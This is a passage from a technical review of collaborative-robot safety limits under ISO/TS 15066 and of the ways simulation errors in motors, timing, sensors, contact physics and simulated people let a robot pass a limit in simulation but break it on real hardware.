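The KUKA arm moved at no more than 1 m/s, a fifth of the speed in the UR10e example, but needed the largest distance of the three. It took 0.43 s to stop, and a person can walk a considerable distance in that time. Slowing a robot therefore reduces the distance less than one might expect, unless the robot also stops sooner. Svarny and colleagues set the intrusion distance to zero because nobody could enter their workspace undetected. They added allowances for the size of the body parts around each tracked point, which raised the stopping distance between the robot's tool and a person's nose to 1.28 m.

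### From a distance to a speed

Engineers can apply the formula by drawing fixed zones on the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner watches a protective field and a larger warning field around it. The robot stops when a person enters the protective field and runs at its normal speed when the warning field is empty. When a person is in the warning field but outside the protective field, the robot's speed rises linearly with the person's distance, so it runs at half speed when the person is halfway across the warning field.

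A controller can also turn the formula round and calculate, at every moment, how fast the robot may move towards the person. With a separation *S* and a braking deceleration *a*, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 - 2a(C - S)} - aT_r - v_h$$

where *C* here stands for the uncertainty of the sensors. Take a robot that can brake at 5 m/s² and reacts in 0.1 s, with perfect sensors and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. It may move at 1.48 m/s when the person is 1 m away and at 0.69 m/s at half a metre. At 0.16 m it must stand still, because the person will cover that distance before it can react at all.

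Researchers mostly criticise the method for stopping robots too often. Pupa and colleagues object that it can slow a robot even when it is moving away from the person, so they limit only the part of the robot's motion directed towards the person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary halts to assumptions such as a constant human speed. They use the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come. Both refinements make the robot more productive, but they depend on sensors that measure how a person is moving. In a simulator, those measurements are exact unless somebody adds errors.

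Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact only with a moving robot. Zanella and colleagues point out that a person can still run into a stationary robot that is working correctly.

### From a pain threshold to a top speed

Zanella and colleagues trace the limits used in power and force limiting mainly to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, not injury, and frail or ill people may be more sensitive than the adults tested. The researchers also measured only slow, sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 permits at least twice as much force and pressure, based on other evidence that tissue tolerates brief loads better.

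The specification converts force limits into speed limits using a simple collision model, which treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring. In Zanella and colleagues' example, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg moves at 1 m/s into a 1 kg body part that is free to move. At the moment of greatest compression, both move at 0.75 m/s. Of the robot's original 1.5 joules of kinetic energy, 1.125 remain as motion and 0.375 compress the tissue. If a wall held the body part in place, all 1.5 joules would compress the tissue, and the peak force would double.

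In general, the energy that compresses the tissue must not exceed what the spring stores at the permitted force:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other. The top speed follows directly:

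$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload.

Svarny and colleagues carry out the calculation for a blow to the chest:

1. Their arm weighs 23.9 kg and carries no payload, so its effective mass is 11.95 kg.
2. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, which gives $\mu$ = 9.2 kg.
3. The permitted pressure for a brief contact is 240 newtons per square centimetre. With a contact area of 1 cm², the permitted force is 240 newtons.
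4. The chest's stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre.
5. The top speed is therefore 240 / √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.50 m/s.

The speed limit depends as much on the contact area as on the pressure limit. If the robot touched the chest with an edge of half a square centimetre, the same calculation would give a limit of 0.25 m/s. A simulator that represents the gripper as a smooth block may omit that edge.

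Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods and chose 0.42 m/s to stay below the calculated speed. The robot worked at full speed until a person came within 1.33 m, plus allowances for body size, and then slowed to 0.42 m/s. In one version, it stopped only when the person's head came too close, because the specification permits no contact between a moving robot and the head.

### Can the hand move out of the way?

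Applying the formula requires deciding what kind of contact to expect. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient from quasi-static contact, but Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show, in a paper also titled *ISO/TS 15066*, that the specification defines them in two ways. One definition depends on whether the body part can recoil, and the other also considers how long the contact lasts. The definitions conflict when a robot strikes a hand lying on a table and, as many modern arms do, detects the collision and backs away at once. The hand cannot recoil, so the contact is not transient, but it is too short to be quasi-static.

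The choice greatly affects the permitted speed. The table applies the formula to a UR10e and a human hand, using Kirschner and colleagues' values of 10.87 kg for the robot's effective mass, 0.6 kg for the hand's mass and 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand's stiffness. A hand that cannot move counts as infinitely heavy, so $\mu$ equals the robot's effective mass.

| Assumed contact | Permitted force | Top speed |
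|---|---|---|
| The hand can recoil | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| The hand cannot recoil, but the contact is brief | 280 N | 0.31 m/s |
| The robot clamps the hand | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The highest speed in the table is almost nine times the lowest, for the same robot and hand. Published calculations also differ. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) treats a brief contact with a trapped hand as transient and gives 0.26 m/s for the UR10e. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives 0.26 m/s without clamping and 0.13 m/s with it for an arm from the same manufacturer. These speeds are lower than those in the table mainly because the arm's moving parts weigh about 30 kg in this calculation, compared with about 22 kg in Kirschner and colleagues' estimate for the UR10e.

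The 2025 edition may not settle how to treat a trapped hand that the robot releases quickly, because its definitions, as Hartmann and colleagues describe them, still depend on whether the body part can recoil.

Kirschner and colleagues then tested what the formula predicts. They drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that imitates a human hand held in place. The speeds came from the middle row's reading, and they had set them slightly below what the formula permits. Each arm struck the device at a point near the centre of its working area and at another 10 to 20 cm farther out:

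| Robot | Speed | Peak force near the centre | Peak force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Five of the eight forces exceeded the 280 N limit, although the formula predicted about 255 N in every case. All four arms pressed harder near the centre, which the formula cannot reproduce because it uses the same robot mass everywhere. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the speeds of around 1.25 m/s that follow from assuming a free hand, because they expected forces above the device's 500 N maximum. For a person's back, the formula mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

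The Techman arm reached 427 N at only 30 mm/s above the 250 mm/s of manual mode. Reduced speed gives an operator more time to get clear, but it does not ensure that the force on a trapped hand stays within the limits.

### How heavy is a robot arm?

The rule of taking half the arm's mass is also in dispute. A person who pushes against a robot arm does not feel a fixed share of its weight. Pushing sideways on the hand of a bent arm turns a few light joints, while pushing along an almost straight arm meets much more resistance. Engineers call the mass felt at one point and in one direction the reflected mass, and calculate it from the arm's joint angles *q*:

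$$m_u = \left(u^{\mathsf{T}} J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{\mathsf{T}} u\right)^{-1}$$

The vector *u* is the direction of impact, *M* describes how the arm's mass resists movement of its joints, and *J* relates the joints' speeds to the speed of the contact point.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 still used half the robot's mass, and cites work that calls this incorrect. *Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2021) compared this rule with the reflected mass on two arms and concluded that the rule can cause errors large enough to affect safety. The reflected mass differed from pendulum measurements by only 1.1 to 7.8%.

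Other researchers consider the rule too cautious. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) calls the rule's results conservative, since a higher mass lowers the permitted speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the speed limit as "severely conservative" because the rule often greatly overestimates the mass. The two positions can both be right, because half the mass may be too much in most of the arm's postures and too little in a few, and a limit has to hold in every posture.

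How much the disputed mass value changes the permitted speed depends on the body part and whether it can recoil. For the Franka arm, half the mass is 5.54 kg, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 2.9 kg in their 2022 tests. If the hand can recoil, using the lower value raises the permitted speed by only 4%, from 1.39 to 1.45 m/s, because the hand is so light that the robot's mass has little effect on the result. If the hand is trapped, the permitted speed rises by 38%, from 0.43 to 0.60 m/s.

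In tests by Kirschner and colleagues, using the more accurate reflected mass permitted a higher speed, which produced larger forces. When the Franka arm moved at 0.40 m/s, the speed based on half the arm's mass, the trapped hand received 289 N near the centre and 228 N farther out. At 0.55 m/s, close to what the reflected mass permits, the forces were 413 and 347 N. The overestimated mass seems to have compensated for part of what the formula leaves out, so correcting only the mass removed an unplanned safety margin.

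Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should not rely on this formula for brief contacts with a trapped body part. A usable model would also need the sensitivity of the robot's collision detection, the force at which it reacts and its braking distance, all of which can vary with the arm's posture. They propose measuring and mapping the forces for each type of robot, so that an integrator could choose a starting speed for tests in the actual workplace. Hartmann and colleagues see a larger role for simulation. They expect accurate models to reduce the number of physical measurements by showing where the highest forces are likely to occur, and perhaps one day to replace the measurements. A simulator built on the specification's two masses and a spring could not do that reliably, since all four arms that Kirschner and colleagues tested would have passed.

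## Why can a limit that holds in simulation fail on hardware?

A robot can stay within a limit in simulation and break it on hardware even if nobody changes the limit or the policy. Suppose its contact force peaks at $q_{\text{sim}}$ in the simulator and must not exceed $L$. If the real peak is higher by an error $e$, the real robot breaks the limit when

$$e > L - q_{\text{sim}}$$

The right-hand side is the margin the robot kept in simulation. Motors, timing, sensors, contact and people all contribute to the error, and training a policy to work fast tends to shrink the margin. An error that makes the robot look safer than it is can cause false confidence, while an error in the other direction can cause a false alarm.

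### Motors and their controllers

A policy usually outputs a target joint position or speed, which a lower-level controller converts into motor torque. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that manufacturers often restrict access to this controller, which may contain hidden filters, rate limits and current caps. General-purpose simulators usually leave these out.

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, describe the consequences for AIREC, a humanoid care robot. They trained a policy in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the resulting movements on the real robot with a 15 kg training mannequin. The simulated joints followed an ideal law:

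$$\tau = K_p(\theta^{\text{cmd}} - \theta) - K_d\dot{\theta}$$

The first term pulls the joint towards its commanded angle like a spring, and the second damps the movement. The real robot used impedance controllers, which regulate how far a joint yields under load, and the researchers did not know their exact equations. The same commands therefore produced different torques in simulation and on the robot, and the difference grew with joint speed. Replaying the movements at a third of the original rate reduced the mismatch.

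Even when it moves slowly, however, AIREC must still support the mannequin's weight. The real robot stops when a commanded torque exceeds the rated limit or when a joint strays too far from its commanded position. It stopped often while lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, because the weight and the precision of the task pushed several joints close to their limits. Miller and colleagues found no direct way to solve this problem.

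When a command called for too much torque, the simulator reduced it to the motor's maximum and let the movement continue. A movement could therefore pass in simulation but trigger a stop on the robot, even with the same torque limit in both. The stops protect the robot but may not be safe for a patient, who could be left suspended above the wheelchair.

The trials provide less evidence of how the policy would have performed, because the robot replayed recorded movements without letting the policy respond to its sensors. The same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

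Engineers can copy a hardware stop into the simulator if they know what triggers it. AIREC also stops if its zero-moment point, a measure of balance, leaves a 12 by 12 cm area. Miller and colleagues ended a simulated attempt with a large penalty whenever this happened, so the policy could learn to avoid it. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) takes the same approach to motor limits, because the real bicycle robot shuts down if it draws too much current.

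### A clock that stops while the robot thinks

Pausing a simulation while the controller computes does little harm if the computation takes a few milliseconds, but a general-purpose AI model may need several seconds. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI models that write and run programs) direct access to a robot's control software. One agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 99.0% of simulated trials on seven manipulation tasks. Simulated time advanced while the robot acted but stopped while the agent deliberated. Chu and colleagues list this as a limitation because a real environment keeps changing during deliberation.

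Take a mobile robot that continues at 0.5 m/s while its model deliberates for 2 seconds. It covers

$$0.5\ \text{m/s} \times 2\ \text{s} = 1\ \text{m}$$

before it can act on the new decision, whereas a simulator that pauses for those 2 seconds records no movement at all. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the default speed in the separation formula, covers another 3.2 m. Making the robot stand still while it deliberates removes the first metre but not the other 3.2. A separate, faster safety controller could stop the robot in time, but then the test has to include that controller.

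Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, measured the effect of the pause directly. They had eight AI models steer a simulated robot through city streets with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, once with the world paused during each decision and once with it running. In the densest traffic, the averages per trip were:

| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
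| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The clock may not account for the whole difference, because the models also received different instructions in the two versions. With the world running, the instructions encouraged shorter moves, which can lead to more decisions and more waiting. The 34 collisions per trip during decisions also look too high for a real street. Each move ends before the next decision begins, so other road users were running into a stationary robot, which most real pedestrians would walk around. This objection applies less to the near-doubling of collisions during movement, which fits the explanation that the robot was acting on outdated images.

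The pause also changed which model looked safest. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions with the world paused, but Anthropic's Claude Fable had the fewest with it running. When Xu and colleagues let the models reason for longer in the running world, collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0. A developer who chose the reasoning setting in a paused simulator could see the small drop in movement collisions but miss the much larger rise in total collisions.

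Much shorter delays can matter for robot arms. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In one simulated task, a 100 ms delay reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the target, moving at 0.1 m/s, travels only 1 cm in that time. In another task, the success rate fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

These policies compute several actions at once, so the later actions in each batch rely on an older image. If the robot executes *H* actions per batch and waits *L* control steps for the next batch, the average age of the image behind an action is

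$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

control steps. For batches of five actions lasting 50 ms each, a delay of 100 ms gives an average age of four steps, or 0.2 s. A paused simulator removes *L* but leaves the first term, which is 0.1 s here. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would therefore be 32 cm from where the image showed them, on average, compared with 16 cm in the paused simulator.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the robot does while it waits. *Homeward* (2026), which presents a method for robot arms whose camera view differs from the one in training, compares two ways of adding a 0.25-second delay. Policies that kept moving using old observations lost 15 to 48 percentage points of task success without the method and 38 to 70 points with it. When the robot held its position instead, success for one version of the method changed by at most 3.3 points, even though the camera kept drifting.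 Both results concern task success rather than safety, and a robot that holds its position may still be in someone's way.

*Reflex* (2026) describes pausing the simulation as the usual practice in simulation benchmarks. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, still does this and notes that its timed tasks do not measure real-time performance. The resulting error nearly always makes the robot look better than it is, especially when its model is slow. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, make the same point about planners in changing scenes.

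### Detecting a person too late

A distance limit works only after the robot detects the person, and a real sensor may miss someone partly hidden or poorly lit. If a sensor takes ten readings per second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 16 cm closer with each missed reading. If the robot's own arm hides the person for half a second, the person comes 80 cm closer, which is more than two-thirds of the 1.17 m separation that Svarny and colleagues calculated for their KUKA arm.

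Combining sensors can add to the delay. Requiring two sensors to agree, as Wang and colleagues' robot did, reduces false detections, but the robot then cannot start to keep its distance until the slower sensor responds.

Adding noise to simulated sensors helps only if the noise resembles the real errors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators use random errors with a fixed spread, whereas real errors depend on distance, surface, lighting and movement, and often persist from one reading to the next. Depth cameras also tend to lose data at the edges of objects. Averaging ten readings reduces independent errors by about two-thirds, but it doesn't reduce an error that is the same in all ten. A robot that filters out simulated noise may therefore still misjudge the distance to a real person.

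Sensor errors can also make the real robot look worse than it is. Suppose a person stands 0.6 m from a robot for 30 seconds, while a sensor takes ten readings per second with independent errors that have a standard deviation of about 5 cm. The smallest of the 300 readings will typically be around 0.46 m. The log would show a false breach of a 0.5 m limit, while a simulator that scores the same encounter from exact positions would record a pass. Engineers need an independent measurement of the distance before they attribute the discrepancy to the policy.

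### Contact forces that depend on the simulator's settings

A simulator calculates movement in small time steps, and a collision may last for only one or two of them. Some physics engines treat colliding objects as perfectly rigid. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes one such engine, which changes the objects' speeds within a single step and needs no value for their stiffness. Other engines let the objects overlap slightly and push them apart like a spring.

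The choice can decide whether a robot passes a force limit. Take a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits a hand at 0.5 m/s. The hand cannot move, and its stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, the value Kirschner and colleagues used. In the rigid model, the robot loses 1.5 newton-seconds of momentum in one step, so the average force during that step is

$$F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

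The spring model gives a peak of $v\sqrt{mk}$ instead. Against the limit of 280 newtons for a brief contact with the hand, the results are:

| Contact model | Steps per second | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 120 | 180 N | Pass |
| Rigid | 1,000 | 1,500 N | Fail |
| Spring, exact solution | Not applicable | 237 N | Pass |

In the rigid model, halving the time step doubles the force, even though the collision is the same. The first row uses 120 steps per second because Miller and colleagues ran their physics simulation at that rate.

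The spring model has a timing problem too. Its force peaks about 10 ms after first contact, but at 120 steps per second the readings are 8.3 ms apart and can miss the peak. The highest recorded force could be as low as 190 N even if the engine calculated the spring's behaviour perfectly. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that spring-like models of stiff objects need small time steps, which slow the simulation, so developers of physics engines accept approximations. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found in *Contact Models in Robotics* that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

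A simulation may reproduce a robot's motion well but still get the force wrong. *GAUGE* (2026) compares several physics engines with repeated real trials and concludes that an engine that matches slow movements may not simulate impacts accurately. Tuning a simulator until its arm follows the real arm's path therefore does not validate its contact forces.

Simulated contact forces can also depend on how an object's shape is modeled. *Force Map* (2023) trains a model to predict contact forces from images. Its simulated forces varied with the mesh, the network of small surfaces that represents an object, and with slight differences in how objects touched. The researchers smoothed the forces over space and time, which suited their purpose, but in a safety test, smoothing could hide the brief peak that a force limit is meant to catch.

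Contact errors can also make a simulator harsher than reality. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a task in which a robot puts a can into a basket. The physics engine PhysX sometimes reported an overlap of about 21.5 mm between parts of the can and basket that were still about 15 mm apart. The engine removed the false overlap within one step, which changed the can's velocity by 4.36 m/s and could throw it across the scene. Correcting one numerical threshold reduced the affected runs of a scripted controller from 18 to 1 in this task, and from 6 to 0 in a task with stacked bowls. Without that correction, a safety test that penalises thrown objects would have counted these simulator errors as failures by the robot.

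### Simulated people

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 13 simulated tasks in which a robot arm works with or around a person. In the "Intruder" tasks, the person disrupts the robot's work. All three policies tested completed only 10% of these tasks. Their safety scores, which combine measures such as avoiding collisions and recovering from disruption, were between 0.72 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.98 in the other tasks.

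Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark is not a real-world safety evaluation, because simulated people cannot fully capture how varied and ambiguous human behaviour is. Software generated 2,000 candidate human movements, of which only 786 passed the checks. The checks removed impossible poses and people passing through objects, but also scenes with invalid camera views and movements that missed their intended targets. This filtering makes the tests easier to run and compare, but it may also remove some of the awkward situations that real people create.

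Each task then had ten movements set aside for evaluation. If one person in twenty behaves in a particular dangerous way, such as reaching back for a dropped object, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen people would do so.

The intruder also follows a fixed schedule, so every policy faces the same disruption. A real person might step back when the arm approaches, making the simulation too harsh, or try to grab the arm, making it too lenient. Liu and colleagues approximate contact by checking how close hands and objects come, without simulating the physical interaction in detail. An engineer could use such a test to look for unsafe proximity, but not to check a force limit.

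A physical stand-in for a person can have similar weaknesses. To train AIREC, Miller and colleagues modelled the patient as spheres and cylinders connected by 15 joints, and in some runs applied random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons to the chest to imitate involuntary movements. The policy learned to hold the simulated patient more tightly, which may prevent a fall but could also increase the pressure on the body. The hardware trials tested the robot's real motors, but with a mannequin that was still simpler than a person. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together, partly to reduce the mismatch with the simulation, whereas a patient's limbs would be free to move. The mannequin also weighed only 15 kg, far less than most adults.

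### Why optimisation makes these errors worse

Rewarding a policy for finishing sooner trains it to move as fast as the rules permit. If only the limit keeps it from going faster, the best policy in the simulator runs exactly at the limit. Small errors would rarely matter if the robot stayed far below its limits, but at the limit they can cause a violation.

Suppose a robot makes ten movements per run with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, a policy that always moves at exactly 0.25 m/s never breaks the limit. Suppose also that the real speed varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s:

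| Intended speed | Violation rate in simulation | Chance of a violation in each real movement | Violation rate in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.22 m/s | 0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The simulated results give no reason to prefer the slower policy, and the faster one finishes its movements 12% sooner. Domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator during training, can produce a policy that stays further from the limit, but only for the kinds of variation that the engineers include.

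Miller and colleagues encountered this tendency with AIREC's balance. They ended simulated attempts that left the stable area, partly to discourage the policy from adopting unstable postures just to finish sooner. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), about a jumping bicycle robot, describes training that starts with generous limits on quantities such as power and landing speed, then gradually tightens them to the hardware's narrow safety margins. The robot is designed to work close to its limits because jumping takes a lot of motor power.

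Optimisation can also increase the error. A policy tries many behaviours during training and keeps those that score well, including some that do so only because the simulator is wrong. In AIREC's simulator, the wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it while lowering the patient. The real chair would have tipped over. Miller and colleagues corrected this by enlarging the chair's simulated outline, so the policy learned to keep clear of it and the real robot no longer touched the chair.

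The same thing can happen when developers choose between finished policies. Suppose 20 policies all press with a real force of 150 newtons, above the limit of 140, and the simulator's error varies independently between them with a standard deviation of 10 newtons. Each policy has a 16% chance of passing in simulation, but the chance that at least one passes is 97%. Developers who keep the policy that passed will probably have chosen one whose force the simulator underestimates, and running the same simulation again would not reveal the error.

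## What can be concluded when the rules change along with the setting?

Simulator errors are harder to measure when the limits also differ between simulation and the real test. Developers often test a robot under a relaxed profile in simulation and a strict one on hardware, and Qin and colleagues provide a profile for each. If the violation rate is higher in the real test, developers cannot tell from the two rates alone whether the real world is harder than the simulated one, the strict rules are harder to keep, or both.

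### Four tests instead of two

To separate the causes, a developer needs results for relaxed and strict rules in simulation, and for relaxed and strict rules on the real robot. Suppose the four tests produced these invented violation rates:

| | Relaxed rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5% | 40% |
| Real robot | 8% | 46% |

Someone who ran only the relaxed simulation and the strict real test would see the rate rise from 5% to 46%, or by 41 percentage points. The other two tests show where the rise comes from, but the answer depends on the order of comparison:

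- Changing the rules first takes the rate from 5% to 40% in simulation, and moving to the real robot then takes it to 46%. The rules account for 35 points and the world for 6.
- Changing the world first takes the rate from 5% to 8% under relaxed rules, and tightening the rules then takes it to 46%. The world accounts for 3 points and the rules for 38.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the move to the real robot adds 6 points under strict rules but only 3 under relaxed ones. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction:

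$$(46 - 40) - (8 - 5) = 3$$

These 3 points appear only when the rules and the world both change, so more data could not show how to divide them between the two. A developer could split them evenly, which would attribute a total of 36.5 points to the rules and 4.5 to the world, but this split is only a convention, and publishing all four rates is more informative.

An interaction between the rules and the setting can have an ordinary cause. Suppose a robot's closest approach to a person in simulation is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.55 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The real robot brakes a little later and comes 3 cm closer on average. If the rule sets a minimum distance of 0.5 m, this difference raises the violation rate from 40% to 46%. If the minimum is 0.22 m, the rate rises only from 5% to 7%, because few runs come that close in either setting.

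A developer who knew only the 5% and the 46% could easily fix the wrong thing. Those two rates would be the same if the simulation had produced 8% under the strict rules and the real test 43% under the relaxed ones. In that case, the rules would account for 3 points and the move to the real world for 38, so the simulator would need urgent work. In the original example, even a perfect simulator would have shown a 38-point rise, from 8% to 46%, when the rules were tightened, so the developer should change the policy instead.

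When the rules and the setting both change, their effects can also cancel out. So although Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot had similar success rates in simulation and reality, this is weak evidence that the simulator was accurate.

With 100 independent runs in each cell of the invented example, chance alone would give the world's 6-point effect under strict rules a 95% interval of about −8 to +20 points. Showing that the 3-point interaction differs from zero would take roughly 2,600 runs per cell, which is easy in a simulator but rarely feasible on hardware.

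The comparison also requires using the limits in the same way in all four tests. In the example, they are used only to score the runs and don't affect how the robot moves. If software enforced the strict limits by slowing or stopping the robot, the violation rate would probably fall, but the strict rules would lead to blocked proposals, slower work or unfinished tasks. A developer who scores the simulated runs but enforces limits in the real ones has changed how the limits are used, as well as the setting and the rules.

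### When relaxed rules are too dangerous on a real robot

The cell that developers most often have to leave empty is the real robot under relaxed rules, because filling it might mean running an arm at full speed near people and counting how often it hits them. Without this cell, the developer can still change the rules first in simulation, where the result goes from 5% to 40%, and then compare that 40% with the 46% on the real robot. The second comparison is the most useful for safety because it applies the strict limits in both settings. The developer still doesn't know whether moving from simulation to the real robot would have had a different effect under relaxed rules.

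Testing the strict rules in simulation takes little time or money, so a developer has few reasons to skip it. Testing hardware without those rules is dangerous, but developers can do part of that test with dummies or in an empty area. An empty area is enough to measure speed, braking distance and the force on a sensor, but not to check whether the robot notices a person. Neither a dummy nor an empty area shows how people react.

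Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, ran a real robot arm with and without a safety filter, software that checks each action and changes it if necessary before the robot carries it out. Their filter slows or stops the arm along its intended path. In one task, the arm puts a fork into a person's mouth. The limit for contact near the eye was 0.001 joules, which a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg reaches at only 2.6 cm/s. For the measured runs, the researchers used a printed face with a cut-out mouth. They fed a real person only in a separate demonstration with the filter on.

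Each row below covers 30 runs without the filter and 30 with it:

| Task | Completed without filter | Completed with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand, different policy | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every run without the filter contained a violation, and no run with it did. The software calculates everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the next moments, and counts a violation if those regions overlap while the robot has more energy than the task allows, even if the two never touch.

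These results fill both real-world cells for this robot. Römer and colleagues also ran tasks in simulation, but for those they reported only whether the robot completed them, so their study doesn't show whether a simulator would have predicted the violations.

### Can old logs be scored under new rules?

A developer who has logs from simulations under relaxed rules may not need to rerun them under strict ones. If the limits are used only to score the runs, the developer can rescore them exactly, as long as the logs contain the measurements and not just the pass/fail results. For example, a run in which the robot's closest distance to a person was 0.4 m passes a 0.3 m limit and fails a 0.5 m limit. The logs must also contain every quantity the new rules use, so a log of only distances isn't enough to check a force limit.

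If the strict profile would have intervened, the log is valid only up to the first intervention. For example, a robot that drives 6 m to a doorway at 1 m/s arrives after 6 seconds, when nobody is there. With a limit of 0.25 m/s, it would arrive after 24 seconds, perhaps just as somebody walks through. The log does not include that encounter, and lowering the recorded speeds to 0.25 m/s afterwards would not add it.

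Rescoring can still give the share of runs with at least one blocked request, but not the number of blocks per run. Suppose a robot under a 1 m/s limit requested speeds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 m/s. Under a 0.5 m/s limit, the software would have blocked the third request. Everything before that request would have been the same, so the run would have contained at least one block. Whether there would have been another cannot be known, because the robot might have responded to the refusal by requesting a lower speed. This method works only if the policy does not know the limit, since an AI model that has read "0.5 m/s" in its instructions may choose different speeds from the start.

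Applying looser rules to a log recorded under strict ones is harder, because the log cannot show what would have happened if the robot had carried out the actions the software blocked.

After a safety filter blocks an action, the outcome depends heavily on what the robot does next. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared responses while keeping the hazard test and its margin the same. Robots that retreated completed substantially more tasks than robots that held still. Filters that changed the requested action as little as possible left considerably more hazard without measurably improving task success. In the block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues found that the policy completed 80% of runs with their braking filter but only 43% with a filter that pushed the arm away from the person. The push moved the arm into positions missing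 from the policy's training examples, and the policy often failed to recover.

An intervention can cause a violation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) ran simulated robot policies in matched pairs of episodes, one with a filter and one without. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 40.4% to 63.4%. It made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe ones unsafe. Estimating the filter's effect by deleting the blocked actions from the unfiltered logs would have missed those seven.

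Traffic complicates rescoring further because other road users respond to the vehicle. Some driving benchmarks use open-loop evaluation, which scores a planned path against a recording where all other road users follow their recorded routes. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the plan step by step and the other vehicles can react. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cover only situations the recorded expert driver reached, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy has to handle situations created by its own earlier decisions.

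Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems on one open-loop and one closed-loop benchmark. The open-loop collision score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the overall closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the open-loop measure of progress along the route. This is limited evidence against rescoring collisions, because there were only eight systems, their collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, and the closed-loop score rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding accidents. The researchers suggest that small deviations that are harmless in a four-second plan build up over a whole drive.

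Rescoring a log can also penalise a vehicle just for not matching the recording. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) therefore reports measures that depend on the recorded route separately from safety and traffic-rule measures that do not.

When a log ends too early to answer the question, engineers can simulate the missing part. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for test drives in which a trained operator could take over from the automated system. They wanted to know what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, and proceeded in three steps:

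1. They started a simulation from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data and the software version that had been driving the car.
2. They checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
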